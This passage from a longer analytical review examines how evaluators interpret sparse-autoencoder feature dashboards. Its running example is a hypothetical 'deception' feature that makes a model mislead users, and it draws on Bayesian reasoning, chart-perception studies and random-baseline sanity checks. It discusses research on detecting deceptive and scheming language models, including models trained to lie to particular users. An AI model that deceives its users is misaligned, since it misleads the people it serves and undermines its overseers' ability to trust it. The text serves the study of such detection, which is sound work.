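In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found a more striking mismatch. They trained a new word that made Gemma answer in one sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls such words machine-only synonyms. The human and machine meanings are somewhat related, since "lack" suggests scarcity, but few people would ask for a short answer that way.

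The team also tested the model's explanations of its new words by putting each explanation into the prompt in place of the word. Across seven concepts, the words themselves closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the target. Longer explanations closed 83%, but the first synonym closed only 25%. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", even the longer explanation closed just 32%. These were words in prompts, not SAE features, but the results give reason for caution about feature labels, which are often only a few words long.

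### What readers do with Variable A and Variable B

*Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* includes a small test of how readers treat meaningless variables, using a pair called "Variable A" and "Variable B". Without a chart, people's ratings of this pair were spread across the five-point causality scale, and the average fell in the middle range of priors. Many people chose a rating above 1, which meant no causal relationship, even though they knew nothing about either variable.

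So readers had no shared prior, as this view predicts, but they still made judgements. Some may have taken the question as a hint that a relationship existed, and others may have picked a number at random.

The pair also belongs to the middling group, for which people who saw a chart were more confident on average. Causal ratings were also higher when the line was steeper. For a pair with an average prior, the study's line-chart equation gives a rating of 2.50 when the line is flat and 3.84 when it is steepest. Readers without a strong belief about a topic would therefore still draw causal conclusions from the chart.

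This evidence is weak. Variable A and Variable B were one of 56 pairs, and the confidence result comes from an exploratory analysis of the whole middling group. "Variable A" also looks like a textbook placeholder, whereas an evaluator who sees an unnamed feature knows it belongs to a real model.

If evaluators behave in the same way, hiding the labels would remove one bias but would not make their readings reliable. They would no longer share a bias towards a familiar story about lying, but they might disagree widely, feel more confident than the data justify and take a steep line as evidence of causation. Disagreement is easier to notice than a shared bias, and independent errors partly cancel out, but both benefits require several people to judge the same panel.

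### How a mechanism claim can fail twice

Engineers measure horsepower with instruments, so people can argue about whether it raises a car's price without doubting that the axis shows horsepower. The axis on feature 4127's panel shows an activation, and someone inferred from examples that this activation represents deception. The claim that a representation of deception makes the model lie could therefore be false because the feature is mislabelled, or because it is labelled correctly but does not cause the lying.

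Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the label is right and, if it is, a 0.6 chance that the causal link holds. The chance that the whole claim is true is:

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

With these invented numbers, an evaluator who takes the label for granted would report 0.6 and present the claim as probably true when, on their own estimates, it is probably false. The 0.6 applies only to cases where the label is right, so the calculation does not assume that the two judgements are independent.

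The remaining 0.58 consists of a 0.30 chance that the label is wrong and a 0.28 chance that the label is right but the causal link is absent. Better evidence about the link reduces only the 0.28. If an intervention raised the probability of the link, given a correct label, from 0.6 to 0.95, the probability of the whole claim would rise to about 0.67, unless the result also supported the label. If the label is wrong, feature 4127 might still cause lying. That would be useful to know, but the evaluator would not understand what else the feature does or when it becomes active.

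A causal prior could inflate the estimates for both the label and the link. An evaluator who expects to find a deception mechanism might put the label at 0.9 and the link at 0.8, which gives 0.72 for the whole claim. With horsepower and car prices, the prior can mainly affect the judgement about the link. An uncertain feature name may therefore give the prior a second way to affect the conclusion, even if leaving a feature unnamed may protect evaluators from it.

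The features are also less fixed than horsepower. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model really uses.

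Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more stability in a smaller setting. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. They counted a feature as recurring when another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either almost all of them or, less often, almost none.

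The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones. They tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs seem to have divided the same region into different features.

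An evaluator can therefore check whether feature 4127 recurs before arguing about what it means. If it does, different teams are at least labelling the same feature, though "deception" may still be the wrong label.

### Whether convergence between models would restore shared meaning

One reply to this view is that models and people learn about the same world, so their concepts should come to match as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work well as the number of tasks grows, larger models are more likely to find a good one, and training favours simple solutions.

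They also derive the result for an idealised world. A model that learns which observations occur close together in time ends up assigning two observations, a and b, this similarity, up to a constant:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

The ratio is how often a and b occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event completely, the ratios would be the same, and an image model and a text model would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences leave things out, and Huh's team accepts that this limits the argument.

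To test the idea, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also warn that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could itself produce convergence. Their finding about colour is more relevant to human readers: the distances between colours in language models resemble the distances that people perceive.

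Critics disagree about how much of this similarity is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that larger models can look more alike by chance because they have more dimensions and more layers where a match could be found. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions. After this correction, the correlation between a global similarity measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between inputs.

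But neighbours can be a coarse measure. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the set from 1,024 pictures to 15 million. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

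Similarity can also come from how models are built. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights resembled each other even more than trained models did. The trained models were similar mainly in how they processed the input, and the similarity did not extend to the later computation that turns the input into an answer. Most claims about mechanisms concern that later computation.

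*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares the shortest networks of links that join all the items in a data set, and finds that models increasingly agree on these links as well as on neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links merely connect an item to its nearest neighbour. They argue that the studies conflict largely because their tests differ in strictness. The fall in overlap on larger data sets comes at least partly from comparing items at shorter distances, and the chance correction can remove a global trend. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

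Even complete convergence would not determine what a feature means. These measures all compare how models arrange their inputs, and the same arrangement can yield different features. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on activations from one model, so the arrangement was identical. In their largest example, most features still differed between runs.

Agreement between models also does not show that they agree with people. Gemma and Gemini both treated "lack" as a request for brevity, perhaps because Google trained both, but that is not the word's ordinary meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about, and may partly reflect spurious correlations. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen as machines surpass human abilities, because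 people will lack concepts for things they cannot yet do.

The evidence for convergence supports some labels more than others. If models share broad categories, a label such as "cars" is a fairly safe guess. "Deception" depends on finer distinctions, such as those between telling a lie, quoting one and writing dialogue for a liar, and the evidence for convergence is weaker at that level of detail. If future models came to share these distinctions with people, features would have the kind of shared meaning that the chart experiments relied on, and there would be more reason to expect causal priors to affect how people read dashboards in the same way.

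## The view that relying on prior beliefs can be correct reasoning

If two evaluators start with different beliefs, the same panel should leave them with different conclusions about what a feature does, even if both reason correctly. Disagreement between believers and sceptics therefore does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. On this view, a prior belief is a problem only if it alters how strong the evidence looks, or if the evaluator had no good reason to hold it.

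### Bayes' rule for feature 4127

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability in light of new evidence. In its odds form it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.80 gives odds of 4. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

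Take the claim that feature 4127, the invented "deception" feature, causes the model to mislead users. A panel shows that the feature is more active in misleading answers than in honest ones. A feature that merely responds to talk of deception would often produce the same pattern, so suppose the pattern would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5.

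| Reader | Prior probability | Prior odds | Ratio used | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.80 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| Believer who overrates the panel | 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.92 |

The readers in the first two rows agree about how strong the panel is as evidence, and both have reasoned correctly. They still disagree about the feature because their prior beliefs were far apart and one weak panel is not enough to close the gap. The sceptic would need seven independent panels of this strength to reach the believer's starting probability.

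### When a belief distorts the evidence

A causal prior distorts a reading when believing a claim changes how strong the evidence for it looks. The reader in the last row treats the ratio as 3 because the panel matches what they expected, so they count the expectation twice.

The difference between 0.86 and 0.92 is small, but the factor by which the odds are too high doubles with each panel. After five independent panels, the believer should have odds of about 30 (a probability of 0.97), while the reader who doubles every ratio has odds of 972 (a probability of 0.999). A sceptic who explains away every panel treats each ratio as 1 and stays at 0.20 however many panels they see.

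An experimenter cannot detect this error from the final answer alone, because someone who began at 0.89 would reach 0.92 by reasoning correctly. The experimenter also has to know where the reader started and how strong the evidence was. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, separate the ways a decision can fall short. People may start from a different prior than the researchers assume, misread the display, revise their beliefs wrongly or choose badly given what they believe. Hullman et al. argue that researchers can blame bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human judgement, only 10 met this standard in even one condition.

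Careful evaluators may also assign different likelihood ratios to the same panel because they disagree about what feature 4127 does if it does not cause lying. One may think it would probably respond to stories about liars, so the panel would be unsurprising even if the causal claim were false. Another may think it would have nothing to do with deception, which makes the panel stronger evidence for the causal claim. Neither reading is distorted, provided that each evaluator's ratio does not depend on how strongly they believe the causal claim.

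The same rule applies to doubts about where the data came from. A surprising chart can reasonably lower a reader's trust in its source and lead them to discount later charts from it. But a panel's likelihood ratio should already include the chance that the panel is faulty, whether or not the reader likes the result. By this standard, the chart readers who questioned the sample only when they disliked the trend were probably distorting the evidence.

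### Errors about the chart and judgements about the world

This definition divides the chart experiments by what participants had to judge. Xiong and colleagues found that changing the variable names shifted people's estimates of a correlation even though the dots stayed the same, which is an error about the chart. The students who saw links between randomly paired drawings and personality traits made the same kind of error.

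*Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* asked participants about the world, for instance about computers and their prices, and they learned only at the end that the data were synthetic. Someone who sees a flat line on an unnumbered chart can reasonably keep believing that faster computers cost more. The higher ratings for plausible pairs therefore do not show a distortion, though they do not rule one out.

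People also cannot avoid using background knowledge when they judge causes, and neither could the readers of the charts with swapped axes. Some practitioners have caught faulty models because a chart clashed with what they already knew.

Dashboards prompt both kinds of question. Evaluators can answer "How closely does feature 4127's activation follow misleading answers in these transcripts?" from the data, and their opinions of deceptive models should not affect the answer. "Does feature 4127 make the model lie?" is a question about the model, and the panel is only part of the evidence needed to answer it.

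### Readers compared with their own priors

The best way to test for overreliance on priors is to record what each person believes, show them data, and compare their new belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (Kim, Walls and colleagues, 2019) did this for proportions, and *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (Karduni, Markant and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to scatterplots. In the second study, participants tilted a line to show the correlation they thought most likely between two named variables, then widened a cone around it to cover the plausible alternatives, both before and after seeing a scatterplot.

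In one experiment, Karduni and colleagues showed 212 people ten pairs of variables, with 100 data points per pair, and compared their updated beliefs about the correlations with three predictions. The first was that people would not change their minds, the second that they would correctly combine the data with their own prior, and the third that they would treat every correlation as equally likely beforehand and follow the data. The third prediction was generally the closest, so people gave their own priors too little weight.

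Many of these participants already agreed with the data, which left little room for their beliefs to change. The team therefore tailored the charts to each person's beliefs in a further experiment with 267 people. Each chart showed either 10 or 100 points from a population whose correlation differed from the person's stated belief by either 0.25 or 1.0. For example, someone who expected a correlation of 0.6 might see data from a population where it was −0.4.

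The number of data points should strongly affect how far a person's belief moves. By a rough calculation, a person who expected a correlation of 0.6, give or take 0.2, and saw a sample correlation of −0.4 should settle at about −0.25 after 100 points but only at about 0.25 after 10. A person who followed the data alone would settle near −0.4 in both cases. Participants' answers were again closest to the prediction that ignored their priors. When the chart included a line for the most likely correlation, beliefs moved by roughly 0.73 for each unit of distance between the prior and the data.

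The exception was a scatterplot with a cone showing the range of plausible correlations. With this display, people changed their beliefs less in response to conflicting data, and the prediction that used their priors did as well as the one that ignored them. Someone who saw only this smaller change might have called it confirmation bias, but here it brought people closer to correct reasoning.

These results count against the idea that chart readers generally cling to their beliefs, but the evidence is limited. Karduni and colleagues suggest that people may have drawn their cones too narrow. If so, their real priors were weaker than they looked, and the neglect was smaller. Being asked for a belief both before and after seeing a chart may also lead people to think their answer should change. In the earlier experiment, people whose priors agreed with the data revised their beliefs less than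 either Bayesian prediction implied.

Even when relying on a prior is correct reasoning, it may not make estimates more accurate. In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) had 222 people estimate relationships from samples of 7, 15 or 30 points. They compared these answers with two calculated estimates, one using the participant's own prior and one using a flat prior, which relies on the sample alone. The flat-prior estimates were the most accurate overall. Their errors had a spread of about 4% of the full range of possible answers, compared with 10% for the estimates using participants' priors and 14% for the participants' own answers.

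People did better than the flat-prior calculation on misleading samples. When a sample's correlation was 0.4 away from what the true relationship would normally produce, the typical participant was about four times closer to the truth. Relying on prior beliefs thus made people more accurate on unusual samples but less accurate on ordinary ones.

The experiment favoured relying on prior beliefs, because Koonchanok and colleagues built the "true" relationships from the average beliefs of 61 other people. Even so, participants were noticeably less accurate on topics where those 61 disagreed. Features inside a model are probably more like those topics than like education and income.

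### Readers compared with causal support

Correlation is only part of a causal judgement. Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, tested causal judgements directly, using a benchmark from mathematical psychology. For two explanations, A and B, it is:

causal support for A = log [P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)] + log [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

This is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, where the log posterior odds are the sum of the log likelihood ratio and the log prior odds. Kale and colleagues gave the explanations equal prior probability, so the log prior odds are zero.

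In their first experiment, 408 people played analysts judging whether a treatment prevents a disease. Each saw 16 data sets of roughly 100 to 1,500 patients, sorted by whether the patients had received the treatment, had a gene that causes the disease, and had fallen ill. Depending on their group, participants saw a text table, an array of icons, bar charts or one of two types of interactive bar chart. They divided 100 votes between "the treatment works" and "the treatment does not work".

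The team measured how far the votes followed the benchmark, on a scale where a slope of 1 is ideal and 0 means the evidence made no difference. The slopes were far below 1 with every display. If the data made the first explanation nine times as likely as the second, for example, an ideal reader would give it 90 votes, while a reader with a hypothetical slope of 0.3 would give it 66. None of the charts reliably did better than the plain table of numbers.

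People also responded more to evidence against the treatment than to evidence for it. When the data favoured neither explanation, most groups gave the treatment too few votes, up to 20 too few with the icon arrays. This shortfall looks more like a sceptical prior than a distortion, and Kale's team suggests that people may prefer explanations with fewer causal links.

The second experiment asked 519 people a harder question, whether the gene caused the disease, stopped the treatment from working, did both or did neither. The slopes were again closer to 0 than to 1, and people again responded more to evidence against an effect. With balanced data, they gave "both" fewer than its fair share, 25 votes, in every group except the one with text tables.

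Participants paid too little attention to sample size in both experiments. With icons and most of the bar charts, their votes followed the benchmark more closely for small data sets than for large ones, so they were less certain than large samples justified. In the second experiment, only 81 of the 284 people who gave a usable description of their strategy mentioned the amount of data.

This failure prolongs disagreements between evaluators. Suppose 100 transcripts give a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the claim about feature 4127, and nine more independent batches each give the same. The combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The sceptic's probability should rise from 0.20 to 0.94 and the believer's from 0.80 to above 0.99, so the two should nearly agree. Evaluators who treat 1,000 transcripts much like 100 will keep disagreeing despite this evidence. The calculation requires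 independent batches, however, and 1,000 transcripts from one role-playing exercise would not provide them.

Kale's participants underweighted the evidence, while Karduni's underweighted their priors. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which people tended to do both. Neither pattern matches the reader who turns 1.5 into 3. But Kale's team did not record participants' own beliefs, so their experiments cannot show whether believers and sceptics judged the same data differently.

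Carelessness may also explain some of the measured insensitivity. The team had planned to exclude everyone who failed either of two attention checks in the first experiment, but that would have removed 48% of the sample, so they used only the easier check.

In a later blog post, *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?*, Jessica Hullman herself questions how closely people should be expected to match the benchmark. She points out that causal support assumes a complete list of explanations, and doubts she would ever feel sure of having thought of them all, even for something as simple as shark attacks and ice cream sales. She also wonders how easily people can turn a feeling of belief into probabilities that add up to 1. In a reply to a reader, she calls absolute comparisons with the benchmark "tricky".

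If she is right, a slope below 1 partly measures the difficulty of expressing a belief as votes. This problem affects the finding on sample size less, because that finding compares the same kind of answer for small and large data sets. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) defends a related approach, which uses an ideal reasoner as a standard even if no human reasons that way. The incomplete list is a bigger obstacle for dashboards, because researchers can list four ways for a gene to affect a treatment, but nobody can yet list everything that feature 4127 might be doing.

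### Where a prior about model internals could come from

Everything so far takes the believer's prior of 0.80 and the sceptic's prior of 0.20 as given. Updating correctly from a baseless prior still gives a baseless answer, and critics can object that nobody knows what a well-founded prior about model internals would be. People's beliefs about deception come from dealing with other people, and that experience may not transfer to models.

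Observers usually work out what an agent believes from what it does and what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to think this method does not work for language models. The method works for animals because their main drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are well known, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. The model's apparent beliefs can also change with the prompt, and in an ordinary conversation it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

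Human lie detection also depends on facts about humans. People are more likely to feel stress when they lie, which interrogators can exploit, but a model need not have any comparable signal. For Smith and colleagues, the easy case is a single feature that activates whenever a model deceives, and such a feature may or may not exist. They expect simpler kinds of deception to come from separate mechanisms with little in common. An evaluator who starts with a prior of 0.80 for feature 4127 has in effect assumed the easy case.

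Agreement among experts would not settle the matter. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Several teams believed their apes were forming sentences, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI safety researchers, who are sincerely concerned and often belong to the same small community, may similarly over-interpret behaviour. If so, ten evaluators who all start at 0.80 may be relying on one shared assumption rather than ten separate reasons.

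The sceptic's 0.20 is no better justified. An even split has the same problem, because it depends on how someone counts the explanations. Kale's benchmark gave each explanation a 50% probability in the experiment with two explanations and 25% in the experiment with four.

The best answer to the objection is that evaluators can take their priors from models instead of people. If researchers had tested 200 features with plausible labels, using interventions and equally large changes to other features for comparison, and found that 60 caused the behaviour named in the label, the starting probability for a new feature of the same kind would be 0.30. Evaluators could use the same records to calculate how strongly a panel supports its label. If 36 of the 60 causal features and 56 of the other 140 had panels like feature 4127's, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 again, and the new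 probability would be 36 out of 92, or 0.39.

These counts are invented, but the method is standard. Hullman and colleagues note that examples with known answers can give participants an approximate prior, so researchers could train evaluators on such examples before asking them to judge new features.

This answer works best for narrow claims that an experimenter can check, such as whether a feature raises the rate of false statements in certain tasks. It works less well for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has a learned reflex, and a model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing a role. Training a false belief into a model does not solve the problem either,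 because researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief.

Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly not fooled, has probably learned only that whining works. Similar tests on models could gradually produce a set of labelled cases. Without one, evaluators have to extend priors from simpler behaviours to strategic deception, and they cannot yet check whether that is justified. Evaluators who start between 0.20 and 0.80 and see a panel with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should end between 0.27 and 0.86, so readers who are given only the final figure cannot tell how much of it came from the starting point.

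## The view that the pictures are weak evidence whoever reads them

Some researchers think the main problem is the methods, not the people who read the results. Common interpretability methods produce plausible pictures even from networks that have learned nothing, so an evaluator with no opinion about deceptive models could also draw the wrong conclusions from them. On this view, correcting evaluators' beliefs would achieve little until the pictures improve.

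Experiments on interpretability methods support much of this view. Tidy examples and high scores are poor evidence that a feature is something the model learned, although trained models do differ from random ones on closer inspection. Unlike the chart studies, these experiments examine the methods directly, but none tested human evaluators.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers explain in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that these spots were noise.

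The analysis divided the scan into small cubes called voxels and tested each one separately. It counted a voxel as active if chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so chance alone would make about 130 of them look active. Signals in neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, so false positives can form a cluster that looks like a brain region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. In 2008, 67 of 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported results without such a correction.

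Nobody believed the result, because everybody knew the fish was dead. In a living volunteer, the same cluster would have looked like a finding. People caught the error because they had a strong prior belief, and evaluators of AI models seldom have one as well founded.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. The researchers use the term "dead salmon" for an analysis that still returns an explanation when they run it on a system that contains no relevant mechanism. In one experiment they used probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using each layer of BERT, an older language model, and did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. They then calculated:

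p = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) ÷ (100 + 1)

Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still preserves some information about which words a review contains, which is presumably enough for a probe to use.

Other results held up, but less strongly. Probes for parts of speech still did better on BERT's middle layers than on random copies. When the researchers tried to read the locations of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model, its representations of the words alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing those representations through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison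 with guessing would suggest.

### Earlier pictures that failed similar tests

Earlier warnings came from saliency maps, attribution charts that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount a 2018 study in which many of these maps looked nearly the same after experimenters replaced everything the model had learned with random numbers. Many also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People notice edges, so the maps looked reasonable even if they had nothing to do with the model. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that inspecting pictures can become a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases.

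Another method, feature visualisation, starts with random noise and adjusts it until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting picture is meant to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a network in which the picture is misleading. They added a circuit that tells photographs from synthetic pictures, and passes on the signal from a feather-detecting unit for photographs and from a donut-detecting unit for synthetic pictures. The final unit responded to feathers in ordinary use, but its visualisation showed a donut. They could scramble the visualisations for a whole layer in this way, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

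That requires someone to tamper with the model, so their test of an ordinary network matters more. They compared how the network processed photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processed a visualisation of the same class. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, it processed the visualisation about as differently from the class photographs as it processed photographs of unrelated things. They also proved that knowing which input makes a unit respond most strongly is generally not enough to predict its response to other inputs.

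Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining the pictures with real examples. Dashboards for language models already show real text, which avoids the problem of synthetic inputs. But a list of top-activating examples covers only the strongest responses, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a developer can manipulate real examples too.

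### Sparse autoencoders trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to SAEs in large language models. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens had really activated the feature.

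In many settings, particularly in the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. But labels scored close to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave the same word new random numbers each time it appeared. One explanation they offer for the random copies' scores is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from any given passage, and random networks largely preserve this sparsity.

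Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would. A label such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and check, so a random model can get a high score from simple features.

Defenders of SAEs made this point in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They blamed the scoring method and noted that Bricken's team had trained an SAE on a model with random weights in 2023. That SAE found many single-token features and others that the team could not interpret. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

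The defence is convincing for individual pages. If the top ten passages for feature 4127, the invented "deception" feature, share a theme but no word, the page does not look like a typical page from a random model. But even on this defence, a good label score is not enough to show that the model learned the feature.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A trained model can also produce tidy pages when parts of the SAE are random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second let them move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The third froze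 the encoder's directions at their random starting values.

They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs in four ways:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.
- The label score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to predict which passages activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.
- Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment or language of a text. Guessing would again score 0.5.
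- Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

The results below are for one common SAE design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features:

| Score | Fully trained | Decoder nearly fixed | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
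| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The version with a nearly fixed decoder had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Some features in the restricted versions had quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on everything. The headline sparse probing result comes from the baseline with a fixed decoder, and the headline causal editing result comes from the one with a nearly fixed decoder. Across several models, layers and SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two scores. The gaps are often small, but most are probably real.

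A "nearly fixed" direction can also still move considerably. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. The team partly answers this objection by tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the similarity it can reach with such a feature to about 0.31. Under the tighter limit, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

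The fixed-encoder baseline is the most relevant one for dashboards, because the encoder determines which passages appear among the top examples. Only about 30% of that baseline's features had label scores above 0.7, so choosing activation patterns at random produces some convincing pages, but far fewer than training does. Because Gemma itself was trained, even those pages may reflect something real in its activations. The experiment gives more reason to doubt that each SAE feature is a separate part of the model's own computation, which a mechanism claim about feature 4127 would require.

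Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what an SAE recovers. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly missed the rare ones. If deception is rare in the text used to train an SAE, the SAE could miss a feature for it. But the artificial features were active independently of each other, which is not true of real language.

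Some of the scores may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. The audit checked how much scores vary between repeated runs, whether they agree with known answers, and whether they distinguish more trained SAEs from less trained ones. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two of the metrics and that the rest are noisier than the field had assumed. This weakens both the evidence for SAEs and the case against them, since a noisy test might miss a real advantage over a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

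### Several explanations that fit the same data

Random baselines cannot solve every problem, because even when a trained model has a real mechanism, evaluators may be unable to tell which explanation is right. A question is identifiable if the available evidence can single out one answer. *Dead Salmons* gives an example of a question that is not identifiable, using a tiny network in which two parts do the same job.

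In a version with feature 4127, suppose that it switches on whenever the model has a reason to mislead the user, and that another feature, number 2050, does exactly the same. The model misleads the user if either feature is on. An evaluator might consider three explanations, which predict the following:

| Situation | What the model does | Only 4127 matters | Only 2050 matters | Either is enough |
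|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to mislead | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads |
| No reason | Is honest | Is honest | Is honest | Is honest |
| No reason, 4127 forced on | Misleads | Misleads | Is honest | Misleads |
| No reason, 2050 forced on | Misleads | Is honest | Misleads | Misleads |

Ordinary transcripts cover only the first two rows, where all three explanations are correct. A panel showing that feature 4127 is active in every misleading answer would be accurate, but it would not help a reader choose between the explanations, however many transcripts it included. A preference for simple explanations would not help either, because the two simplest are equally simple and both wrong.

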